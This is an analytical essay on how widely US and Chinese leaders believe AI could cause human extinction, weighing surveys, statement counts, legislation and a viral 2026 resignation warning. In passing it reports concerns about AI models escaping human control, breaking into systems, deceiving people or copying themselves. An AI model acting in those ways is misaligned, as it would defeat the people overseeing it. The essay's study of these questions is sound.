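Campaign groups can help politicians word their concerns. In January 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron told the House of Lords that the arrival of superintelligence was "the most pressing issue facing humanity". He began by thanking ControlAI for its support in preparing the speech, according to the official record, Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026). That support was not improper, and he may have held this view long before ControlAI contacted him. But ten speeches prepared with the same group's help would be weaker evidence of spreading concern than ten that politicians had written independently.

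Signatures are in one respect better evidence than survey answers, because politicians who sign risk ridicule from opponents and journalists, which anonymous respondents don't. A cross-party group of British MPs went further in March 2026 and tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, to a cybersecurity bill. This shows real commitment from a few people, but not what the rest of Parliament thinks.

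### Who answers, and who doesn't

Officials have become harder to survey. The Elections and Voting Information Center (EVIC) at Reed College regularly surveys US local election officials. Its response rate fell from 36% in 2018 to 29% in 2023, according to its *2023 LEO Survey Methodology Report*, and to 21.2% in 2024 (EVIC 2025). Scholars of local government have had similar trouble. Urban Affairs Review's *What is the future of survey-based data collection for local government research* covers 176 surveys of city and county officials, from articles published between 2010 and 2021. More than 70% of those surveys targeted unelected staff, so a survey of "local government" often includes few or no politicians.

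By these standards, 111 responses from 350 invitations (32%) is a good response rate. But the results can still be badly wrong if the people who respond are the ones who care about the subject.

A survey like IST's could overstate concern even if everyone answered honestly, because officials interested in AI risk may be more likely to respond. Suppose 300 of 1,000 security officials take a strong interest in AI risk. Of those 300, 60% see at least a 5% chance of a catastrophe, compared with 15% of the other 700, so the true share is 28.5%. A think tank invites all 1,000 to take a long survey about AI, and 60% of the interested officials respond but only 20% of the others. It gets 320 responses, a rate of 32%, and 40% of the respondents see at least a 5% chance. Both figures match IST's, but the true share is more than eleven points below 40%.

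These numbers are invented, but there are signs that IST's sample is skewed in the same direction. About 93% of its respondents had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. Snowball sampling can make this skew worse, because people who work on AI risk tend to recommend others who do. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who think AI is an important policy issue. In the foreword, by contrast, IST's chief executive and a retired general write that the sample size was meant to keep the group from being too biased in either direction, but adding respondents from the same networks wouldn't prevent that.

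IST invited 350 people to take its survey. Because the views of those who didn't respond are unknown, the share of all 350 who see at least a 5% chance of catastrophe could be anywhere from about 13% to 81%.

Specialists' answers can't show how widely officials share the concern, because specialists don't represent their less interested colleagues. They may worry more because they know more, so their opinions might still deserve extra weight on how dangerous AI is.

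### Former officials and anonymous answers

People who have left government have more time for surveys and risk less by being frank. In March 2023, the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American research group, asked 299 current and former security officials about the support they had received from the intelligence agencies. Of the 86 who responded, only 24 (27.9%) were still in government, according to The Cipher Brief.

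Including former officials hardly mattered for that subject, because they can remember how good their briefings were. But AI changes much faster, and someone who left the Pentagon in 2023 may never have seen a classified assessment of the models of 2026. Former officials may also now work for a think tank that studies AI risk or a company that sells AI. Some may have served under a president from the other party, so their views on regulation can differ from their successors' for reasons unrelated to AI. These influences don't all bias the result in the same direction, so simply raising or lowering it can't correct for them. IST could at least show how much they matter by publishing current and former officials' answers separately.

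Anonymity can also change the answers. IST kept its responses confidential, and in its press release it contrasts a strong private consensus for mandatory regulation with the lack of broad public calls for it. If officials want rules that they won't ask for in public, counting speeches would understate their concern.

But the evidence for that consensus is weak. It comes from the optional section on cybersecurity, which 42 people answered. The 93% had endorsed some kind of regulatory standard for AI's cyber risks, and only 26% of the section's respondents chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. Many respondents were no longer in government, so if they were silent in public, fear for their careers may not have been the reason. A better test would ask serving officials the same question twice, once anonymously and once on the record.

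Even with confidentiality, the 16 people who answered IST's questions in an interview may have wanted to seem thoughtful about AI risk, because they were talking to an organisation that studies it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues doubt that this affected the overall results much, which is plausible because the group was so small.

None of these surveys covers sitting national leaders or Chinese officials. The nearest evidence from China is Corvino and Li's survey of students, and serving officials there would have even more reason than those students to worry about who might read their answers. A promise of anonymity is hard to keep for national leaders in any country because there are so few of them. If a pollster surveyed a cabinet of twenty and published the results by department, journalists could identify who gave each answer.

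## How many decision-makers in Washington and Beijing hold strong threat views?

Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the next US Congress who have made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously, or about 30% of the 535 members. An earlier count that Amram built on, from January 2026, found 11 to 14 members (2% to 3%) concerned about the safety of very advanced AI. China's top leaders have said so little in public about extinction or permanent loss of control that a similar count for them would be close to meaningless.

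Neither American figure measures the share of members who hold a strong threat view. Estimating that share requires assumptions about how politicians' statements relate to their beliefs, and the estimate depends heavily on which assumptions we make.

### The January count

To estimate from public statements what share of a group holds a view, a researcher lists the members, collects what each has said about AI, and applies a rule for which statements count as expressing the view. Suppose *S* of the *N* members have expressed the view and *Q* have said nothing about AI. If everyone who expressed the view holds it, and nobody who talked about AI without expressing it does, the true share is between *S*/*N* and (*S* + *Q*)/*N*.

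The January study cost a few hundred dollars. It used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for each member's statements about AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the members on how seriously they took AGI, how concerned they were about existential risk, and how much they focused on competition with China. The scoring instructions reserved the highest existential-risk scores for politicians who see AI as a danger to humanity, not just to the United States. The study's checks of many of the quotations against their sources found few errors, but its spot checks of the scores found considerable noise.

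The study lists 21 members who take AGI seriously and gives each a short label. Sorting the labels gives these totals:

| Group | Members | Share of 535 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| concerned about safety | 11 | 2.1% |
| somewhat or possibly concerned about safety | 3 | 0.6% |
| concerned only or mostly about losing an AI race to China | 7 | 1.3% |
| other statements about AI | 363 | 67.9% |
| no substantial quotes about AI | 151 | 28.2% |

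The 21 members who took AGI seriously were evenly split between the parties, with ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent. Their conclusions differed by party. Sanders and nine of the ten Democrats were at least somewhat concerned about safety, compared with four of the ten Republicans. The other six Republicans worried only or mainly about China.

The lower bound is therefore 11 of 535, or 2.1%, rising to 2.6% if we include the three doubtful cases. If all 151 silent members also held the view, the total would be 162 to 165 members, or 30% to 31%. (It is a coincidence that Amram's total is also 162. His 162 had all made statements, whereas nearly all of these had said nothing.)

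The true share could fall outside either bound. The upper bound assumes that none of the 370 members who spoke about AI without voicing concern about safety were privately worried. If one in ten of them were, it would rise by 37 members, to about 38%. One of the seven in the China group, the Republican Bruce Westerman, said that humankind might have been better off without discovering AI, but that "the cat's out of the bag". He may well see a grave danger and think racing is the only option left.

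The lower bound is also uncertain, because "concerned about safety" covers more than existential risk. Only about six of the 14 quotations chosen for the concerned members refer to AI taking over, destroying the world or ending humanity. Counting only those would put the lower bound nearer 1% than 2%. Senator Mike Rounds's quotation is about criminals using AI to create pandemics, and Senator Chris Murphy's is about the collapse of democracy. The evidence given for Representative Dan Crenshaw is that he once recorded a podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of doom arguments.

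### What silence can mean

Most of the 151 silent members were probably just working on other things. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who is studying for a master's degree in computer science, guessed in March 2026 that perhaps 25 of about 430 House members were following AI policy seriously (MeriTalk's *Beyer Says Lawmakers Are Behind on AI Policy, Calls for Bipartisan Action*). It would be wrong to count a member who has never considered whether AI could end humanity as either a sceptic or a believer.

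Other members of Congress may have views that they keep to themselves. The households of at least 105 members hold investments in AI companies or their suppliers, worth between $75 million and $287 million in total, according to an analysis covered in Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested*. These investments might discourage some of them from talking about catastrophe, although several members with large holdings have supported stronger regulation.

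Members of Congress can also hide disbelief. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a senior House Democrat who would speak only anonymously about Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic that week. "I think he's wrong," the lawmaker said, adding that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. The same lawmaker supported a new select committee on AI, partly because it would save their staff from having to learn the subject. A count of worried members based on public support for the committee might have wrongly included this one.

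Some policymakers seem silent only because a search missed them or because their concerns fall outside its definition of the risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senators intro bipartisan AI bill to mitigate existential risks* describes a bill from Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan as the first detailed legislation to deal only with extreme risks from the most advanced AI. Romney has since left the Senate, and none of the other four are among the January study's 21. Their absence reflects the kind of risk the senators had in mind, since a senator can fear people misusing AI without expecting it to escape human control. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a framework that four of the five published earlier, which is about terrorists and foreign adversaries using AI to develop biological,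 chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

### What speech can mean

Politicians choose their words for an audience, and their offices will revise them. In June 2026 a journalist at the news site NOTUS sorted 256 members of Congress by their general attitude to AI and emailed every member to ask whether the label was right. Her article, *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, describes the anxious calls and messages she then received from the staff of Democrats she had labelled "critical". She had originally put a dozen more Democrats in that category. One was Representative Dave Min, who had said he feared AI would lead to "a revolution". After his office sent a statement that began by talking about exciting innovation, she moved him to "mixed". His beliefs probably hadn't changed much in between.

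Almost none of this was about extinction, but a count of strong threat views has the same problem. A statement is better evidence of belief if the politician made it before it was popular, repeated it to different audiences, or gave something up by making it. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, do fairly well by this standard. They introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* nearly a year before Coxon resigned. The testing it proposed was partly meant to help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, escape human oversight or "pose existential threats to humanity" (as reproduced by congress.wiki). But the senators could propose this testing without taking a view on how large the danger is.

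Beyer is hard to classify for a different reason. He calls himself an "AI optimist", but he has also said that Congress can't ignore the end of humanity while serious people worry about it, because even a one-in-a-thousand chance sometimes happens. This is close to Bostrom's argument that a small probability of losing everything can justify a great deal of effort. Whether it fits the definition of a strong threat view depends on whether one in a thousand is a "real chance", and two careful coders could disagree about that.

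### Congress after the September warnings

Coxon's post on 8 September 2026 changed what members of Congress were willing to say. Within three days dozens of them, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to Solender. Some Republicans in important positions also spoke up. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said on television, "This is scary stuff" (Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*), and Lichtenberg quotes him calling the risk "scary as hell".

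Cruz backed up his remarks by supporting legislation. But the bill he had in mind, which the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was writing, was aimed at nuclear and biological threats that AI might make possible. It would have developers test their models with government experts. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on it with her and had said in July that it would deal with "catastrophic risks" from AI (The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules*). Cruz was clearly alarmed, but it is harder to tell from these remarks whether he thinks AI might permanently escape human control.

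Sanders is probably the clearest example of a strong threat view in Congress, because he has warned of the danger from AI for months and attached those warnings to a drastic policy. In April he brought American and Chinese researchers together on Capitol Hill to discuss the danger (Wong 2026, *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*). His Senate office's page for the event, *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, includes the line "This is not science fiction". On 3 September, five days before Coxon's post, he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and halt the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules. According to Common Dreams, Sanders said there was "a very real possibility" that AI could escape human control once it surpassed human intelligence.

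The bill covers more than its name suggests. According to the summary quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), its definition of "artificial superintelligence" includes systems that only "match" human cognitive performance, which most people would call AGI. It also includes any system capable enough to dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the US government.

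Several other proposals address loss of control more modestly. The Frontier Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have a bill meant to ensure that developers can shut their systems down. Both bills date from July, before Coxon's post, so they can't be a reaction to it. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced a third, the Stop Rogue AI Act, the day after the post. It would have a federal agency write guidelines for tracking AI agents. A member of Congress could support any of these bills out of fear of extinction, or out of concern about lesser harms, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers.

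On 15 September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately, "before true catastrophes occur". The letter focused on infrastructure and the financial system (FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*). Speaker Mike Johnson had already said such legislation couldn't be rushed. He then cancelled the last day of votes, and Congress left for the midterm elections without passing a law to regulate AI.

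After the elections, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Their announcement named "loss of control over advanced systems" as one of three dangers, alongside misuse and threats to national security (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The founders make up 6% of the House, the same share that Beyer had guessed were paying attention in March. But joining takes little commitment, and the caucus also promises to protect innovation, so membership is weak evidence of how likely a member thinks a catastrophe is.

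### From 3% to 30%

Amram published his count on the same day. He had Claude grade every member of the next Congress, then checked nearly all the senators' grades himself and changed a few. He couldn't check the House as thoroughly. After his changes, 42% of the Senate and 28% of the House had an A or a B.

The two counts measure different things, so they don't show a tenfold rise in ten months. The January total covers only members who took AGI seriously and were concerned about its safety. Amram's covers statements that take "catastrophic risk" seriously, which could include those of a senator worried about bioweapons. It also covers the Congress that will sit from January 2027, so some of the people counted aren't decision-makers yet. And a B evidently doesn't require strong concern. Amram gives one to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and an A to Senator Chris Van Hollen,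 who wrote that the most advanced models "pose risks for all of humanity today".

Still, some of the increase must be real, at least in what members say. Dozens of them called for action in a single week, and the January study had found no alarming statements from many of them. Hindustan Times quotes Sam Silverman, an adviser on technology and politics, who thought it was the first time most politicians had heard directly from a researcher. If so, many members formed a new view that week. Others may have held it for years and only then felt safe expressing it. The counts can't distinguish between these groups or show how many members were simply joining in.

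A better count would need to apply one fixed rule to statements from before and after September, with separate categories for extinction, loss of control and misuse. Two people should grade each member independently, to show how often they disagree when using the same rule. A separate grade for members who have explicitly rejected the danger would also help distinguish sceptics from members who have never thought about AI.

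### What Trump has said

President Trump is one of the few decision-makers who have said directly whether they worry about extinction from AI. When reporters asked him on 10 September whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any," and added that his concern was what would happen if the United States didn't win (Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*). He told another reporter, "We'll always have something to stop them" (Los Angeles Times' *'It's going to be fine'* (2026)). That answer rejects the doom argument's claim that people couldn't stop a dangerous AI, as did about a third of the experts in Field's survey.

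Four days later, he posted that the idea of AI taking over and destroying the world is a "hoax". In another post, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!'*).

Trump has sounded more cautious on other occasions. He had previously supported kill switches for AI. After meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, he said they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives, including Amodei and Musk. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee (IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). In November, after meeting Xi again, he said of superintelligence, "It may be too super" (jacquesthibs,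 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*).

The accord is weak evidence that Trump has adopted a strong threat view. It isn't legally enforceable, although he called it "morally binding" (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). It singles out the dangers of cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems they weren't meant to enter (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). The last is a kind of loss of control, but a president could want companies to prevent it without thinking it might become permanent. At the event, Trump said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and he could also have signed mainly to reassure voters.

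His statements are easiest to reconcile if he thinks AI is extremely powerful, wants someone to keep it in check, and is confident that someone can. That isn't a strong threat view. The September denials aren't conclusive either, because he has political reasons to play the danger down. But he made them several times within a week, at least once when asked directly about the danger.

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered the government to use the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". This will make these counts harder to repeat, because a search for officials who mention superintelligence will now also return officials discussing ordinary AI, such as chatbots in the tax office.

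Views within his administration seem to differ. A senior industry source told the Los Angeles Times that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most worried about an unchecked intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. The source also said "most of the administration is accelerationist", meaning it favours developing AI as fast as possible. This is one anonymous person's impression, from an industry that was lobbying the government at the time, but it is one of the few pieces of evidence about what senior officials think in private.

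### What Beijing has said

A count like Amram's wouldn't work for China. The most important decision-makers there are the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top body. They don't post reactions to resignations in California or compete for attention by proposing rival bills. When officials speak about AI, they usually repeat an agreed line, so statements from ten officials may be evidence of only one decision.

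In 2024, Wasil and Durgin made the most direct comparison of the two countries. They started from the usual Chinese term for AGI, searched for related terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and collected statements by officials and academics who advise them. They did the same for the United States. They found Chinese warnings about intelligence explosions, machines that deceive people or copy themselves, and AI that would harm humans to protect itself. They concluded that experts in both countries acknowledged extreme risks from AI.

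That conclusion is sound, but it is about experts. Of the seven Chinese statements Wasil and Durgin quote on safety and security, four are from academics and three are from one set of requirements written by a national standards committee. None is from a national leader, while the American statements on the same subject include words from nine sitting members of Congress. Wasil and Durgin also looked only for people who acknowledged the risks, and they describe their search as neither systematic nor comprehensive. Their search can show that such views existed in both countries, but not how common they were.

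When Chinese officials say that AI must stay "controllable", they may mean that people should be able to control the AI, that the party should be able to control its output, or both. The standards document tells AI companies to be careful with models that can deceive humans, replicate themselves or modify themselves. It also tells them to suspend a user who types three illegal or "unhealthy" requests in a row, and lists content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system as a main security risk.

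The same few experts also appear repeatedly. Zeng Yi, who heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing, is one of the four academics that Wasil and Durgin quote. He was also on the panel that Sanders convened in April 2026, and in January *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, had published a dialogue with him about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. These three appearances show that the authorities are willing to give one adviser a platform, but they don't show that three officials are worried.

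When asked about the American researchers' warnings on 15 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that countries should strengthen safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and that no single country or company could solve the problem alone. He didn't repeat or endorse the researchers' claim that AI could kill everyone (Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026)). The day before, the Chinese authorities had released a new version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, with an updated classification of risks.

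### An essay in a party journal

A much stronger statement appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The essay, bylined Qing Yuan, makes a short doom argument. It warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and there might even be major risks "that threaten human survival". Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs.

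The warning is one sentence in a long essay. It comes after sentences about faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons, and before complaints about the gap between rich and poor countries and the export controls of "individual countries", a common term for the United States. jacquesthibs points out that the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and that some Chinese readers take the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

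The essay is evidence that the statement is now acceptable. Editors of a party journal don't print a claim about human survival by accident, and an official who wants to raise the subject in a meeting can cite it. On 27 November the journal's website ran the same passage again in a shorter article. Because the wording is identical, the repeat doesn't count as a second piece of evidence, but it suggests that nobody senior had objected in the meantime.

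Qing Yuan's essay can't show that Xi or his colleagues believe the claim about human survival. That sentence is Qing Yuan's own. The essay also quotes a milder speech that Xi gave at a conference in July, in which he spoke of great opportunities and "governance challenges", and of strengthening risk awareness so that AI stays safe and controllable. Beijing could also find the claim useful even if nobody there were frightened, because a danger that crosses every border is a good argument for international governance. China wants the United Nations to lead that governance, and the essay praises a new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai as a major Chinese initiative.

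Such an essay is some evidence that China's leaders hold a strong threat view, but it doesn't settle the question. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that they hold this view. Suppose also that *Qiushi* would print a sentence like this with 60% probability if they did and 30% probability if they didn't, because the sentence is useful either way. Its appearance then raises the chance to (0.2 × 0.6)/(0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3), or one in three. The starting numbers are guesses, but the result is reasonable.

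The talks between the two presidents added little evidence on this question. They met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the essay came out. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Bessent said that people would keep a role in military decisions, according to jacquesthibs. In its brief account, the Chinese government said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Someone could support that wording out of fear of a permanent loss of control, or with only drones in mind.

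Of the seven men at the top in Beijing, a strict count of explicit public statements gives a lower bound of about zero who hold strong threat views. The upper bound is all seven, since nobody can rule any of them out. That range is too wide to be a useful estimate. We can say only that the party now allows the argument in its most serious journal, and that its leaders talk about control without saying what they think would happen if they lost it.

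### Counting heads or counting power

Even an exact count of the members of Congress who hold strong threat views would be only a partial answer, because decision-makers don't have equal influence. Ten House members can sign a letter asking for a vote, but the Speaker decides whether to hold one.

Suppose a country's president has 50% of the power over AI policy, the speaker who controls which bills reach a vote has 20%, and 100 legislators share the remaining 30% equally, so that each has 0.3%.

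| Who holds a strong threat view | Share of the 102 people | Share of the power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 legislators | 29% | 9% |
| 30 legislators and the speaker | 30% | 29% |
| 30 legislators and the president | 30% | 59% |
| all 100 legislators, but neither leader | 98% | 30% |

If the president adopts a strong threat view, the headcount rises by one point and the weighted share by fifty. Trump's opinion is therefore worth more study than that of any twenty House members, and not knowing Xi's view is a much more serious gap than not knowing the views of the 151 Americans who have been silent. Where one person dominates, the weighted share is close to 0% or close to 100%, and our estimates for the other decision-makers barely affect it.

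The weights in the example are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones, which also vary by decision. Trump didn't need Congress's approval to sign the accord or rename AI. To pass a law over his veto, Congress would need two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Amram's count of 42 senators and 120 representatives is 25 and 170 short. With the president's support, a bill would need 218 votes in the House, 98 more than Amram's count, and usually 60 in the Senate to end debate, 18 more than the count.

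But members don't need a strong threat view to vote for a law. The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong still wanted an AI committee, and a bill on testing models for bioweapons could attract members who find talk of extinction silly. A modest safety law could therefore probably get more votes than there are believers. The ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar want would probably get fewer, since many members with an A or a B may think a ban would let China take the lead.

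A plain headcount is better for showing how far the arguments have spread among politicians. It also gives some idea of who might be in charge later. Van Hollen is challenging Schumer to become Senate majority leader, according to Amram. Both are already among the 42 concerned senators, so the total will be the same whoever wins, but the winner will decide which AI bills the Senate votes on.

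## Did public concern make the warnings spread?

Two days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X, his post had more than 150 million views, according to Forlini (2026). Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Public fear looks like an obvious explanation for the reach of Coxon's warning. Many people already feared that AI could end humanity, and people notice and share warnings about things they already fear.

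Many people told pollsters they were at least somewhat concerned, which supports the premise that many were afraid if that level of concern counts as fear. It is plausible that frightened people pass warnings on, but I know of no data on who shared these posts or why. People also share posts they find outrageous or absurd. Most people who expect extinction from AI don't treat AI as a top issue, so it isn't obvious that they would make an effort to spread warnings.

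The main objection is that steady public concern can't by itself explain why a warning suddenly spread widely. In response to YouGov's repeated question, 46% of Americans in April 2023 and 45% in the spring of 2026 were concerned about AI ending the human race. If that much concern was enough to spread Coxon's warning across the internet, it should have done the same for earlier warnings.

Concern did change somewhat, though, and small changes can matter a great deal when something spreads from person to person. YouGov's figure was 36% in late 2024 and had risen by a quarter by 2026. Suppose 1,000 people see a post, and each viewer brings in 0.9 new viewers on average. After twenty rounds, about 8,900 people have seen it, and each round adds fewer viewers than the last. If each viewer brings in a quarter more, or 1.125, about 87,000 people have seen it after twenty rounds, and each round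 adds more. A modest rise in concern since 2024 could therefore have greatly increased Coxon's reach. But it can't explain why warnings spread further in 2026 than in 2023, because just as many people were concerned in 2023.

### Fear that came before the warnings

People feared extinction from AI long before the warnings of 2023. In spring 2015, the Monmouth University Poll asked 1,005 Americans by telephone how worried they were that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Of those, 16% were very worried and 28% somewhat worried, or 44% in all.

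Hardly any of the worried respondents can have got their concern from following the debate. Only 12% of respondents had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, and 35% had heard nothing at all. Of those who had heard nothing, 47% were worried, compared with 44% of those who had heard a lot. People who had heard nothing are also unlikely to have read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published the year before.

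When Monmouth University Poll (2023) repeated the question in late January 2023, 55% were worried. The 11-point rise since 2015 is probably real, because the margin of error for the change is six to eight points, depending on how much the 2015 sample's weighting added to it. The 2023 poll was taken after ChatGPT's release but before the open letter asking for a pause and before Geoffrey Hinton left Google. The people who signed and publicised those warnings may therefore have found a public that was already more worried than in 2015.

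General pessimism about AI didn't rise with the fear of extinction. In 2015, 42% of respondents expected AI to do society more harm than good, and in 2023, 41% did. The figure was 39% in 1987, when another pollster asked the same question.

A 2018 survey asked a more demanding question about extinction. YouGov questioned 2,000 American adults on 6–14 June that year, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Executive summary*. The center, then part of the University of Oxford, asked how good or bad it would be for humanity in the long run if machines could one day do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. The chapter *High-level machine intelligence* reports that 12% chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. Another 22% expected the effect to be bad on balance, 26% expected it to be good, and 18% didn't know.

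That 12% doesn't mean that fear had fallen sharply since 2015. Respondents could choose only one overall outcome, so someone who gave extinction a one-in-ten chance but otherwise expected great benefits would probably have chosen "good". Monmouth would have counted the same person as worried.

The 2018 respondents didn't treat AI as an urgent danger. Each rated five of fifteen global risks, and AI ranked among the less likely and less harmful over the next ten years. *General attitudes toward AI* suggests that Americans either didn't see AI as a serious global risk or expected the danger to come later. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that the advanced machines would exist by 2028, so anyone who expected the danger later must have expected a delay between the machines' arrival and the harm.

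The argument's first premise is true, but it was also true in 2015, when roughly as many Americans were worried as in 2026. The comparison is inexact because the questions and pollsters differ. This concern did little to make doom arguments prominent at the time. In its report on the 2018 survey, the center observed that public opinion hadn't shaped much of the conversation about AI policy.

### Four posts on X

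Comparing Coxon's post with earlier ones is the most direct test of whether existing public fear explains its success. The table adds a fourth post, an essay by the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer, because it appeared in the same week as Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter.

| Post | Date | Reported views | Main warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leike leaves OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million | safety is losing out to new products |
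| Sharma leaves Anthropic | February 2026 | 1 million in 48 hours, with other counts above 7 million and above 10 million | the world faces several crises at once |
| Shumer's essay | February 2026 | 73 million in about two days | AI will change society sooner than people think |
| Coxon leaves Anthropic | September 2026 | 115 million after a day, 150 million after two | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade |

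Estimates of how many views Sharma's letter received vary widely. Lichtenberg gives roughly 1 million, which would make Coxon's audience more than a hundred times larger. But The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* gives more than 7 million, and Notebookcheck's *The world is in peril* gives more than 10 million. By the highest count, Coxon's post still got about fifteen times as many views, but Sharma's letter was widely seen too.

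View counts are also a poor measure of how many people took in a warning. X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, and can count the same person more than once. PBS reported that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, and SmarterX's *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million* equated the views of Shumer's essay with more than a third of X's users. Both seem to have counted views as people. QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026) calls X's figures "not-always-reliable", and Om.co's *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026) expresses confidence that very few people finished Shumer's 5,000-word essay.

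Shumer's success is hard to explain by the public mood alone. *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) compared the moment to February 2020, when most people thought worry about a distant virus was overblown. The essay reached far more screens than Sharma's letter did in the same week, in the same country and on the same site. Public concern about AI can't have changed much in a day or two, so the difference must be due to something about the posts themselves or to luck.

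### What was different about Coxon's

Leike's and Coxon's messages were quite different, although Lichtenberg calls their posts "nearly identical". Leike complained about one company's priorities, and Sharma wrote partly about the difficulty of living by one's values. Readers need no knowledge of the industry to understand Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone. If he had written about safety culture, his post might have drawn about as much attention as Leike's.

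Coxon also told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he gave up his equity by leaving two months before any of it vested, so he had nothing to gain from making Anthropic's technology sound powerful. That answers the common suspicion that AI companies' warnings are a kind of advertising. But Axios published this detail on 9 September, when the post already had over 115 million views, so it can't account for most of the early spread.

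Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger gave his own estimate of the odds of extinction, and safety researchers Samuel Marks and Joe Benton supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". This support gave readers less reason to dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled employee. It probably helped most with journalists, who could now report a dispute inside a major company instead of a single post.

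The Hugging Face break-in in July and the open letter from AI companies' staff that followed made the warning easier to believe. Leike had no comparable incident to cite in May 2024.

Politicians responded much faster than before. Besides the Americans who spoke up, a former Treasury minister in Britain called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg counts this response among the things that set the episode apart. But most of it came after the post had spread widely, so it can help explain why the story lasted for weeks, though not how the post got its first 100 million views.

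Chance may explain the rest. An early share by an influential account, or a high ranking from X's algorithm, can give one post an advantage that grows with every round of sharing. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) cites an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts as evidence that cultural "winners" are hard to predict because so much depends on what the first few people choose. If we could rerun September 2026 several times, Coxon's post might get 150 million views in some runs and 5 million in others.

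Four posts with at least six differences between them are too few to show how much each difference contributed. But the comparison does rule out the simplest version of the argument, that public concern alone determined how far a warning spread, because the same public, with roughly the same level of fear, responded very differently to warnings from similar people.

### An audience with other grievances

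People might also have been receptive to Coxon's warning because they were angry with AI companies about something else. The best evidence comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which interviewed the same people twice in 2026.

| Answer | February–March | June–July | Change in full samples (95% interval) | Change among people interviewed twice (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
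| AI will affect the US badly over ten years | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) | −1.4 (−5.1 to +2.3) |
| oppose new data centers in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) | +12.5 (+9.0 to +16.1) |
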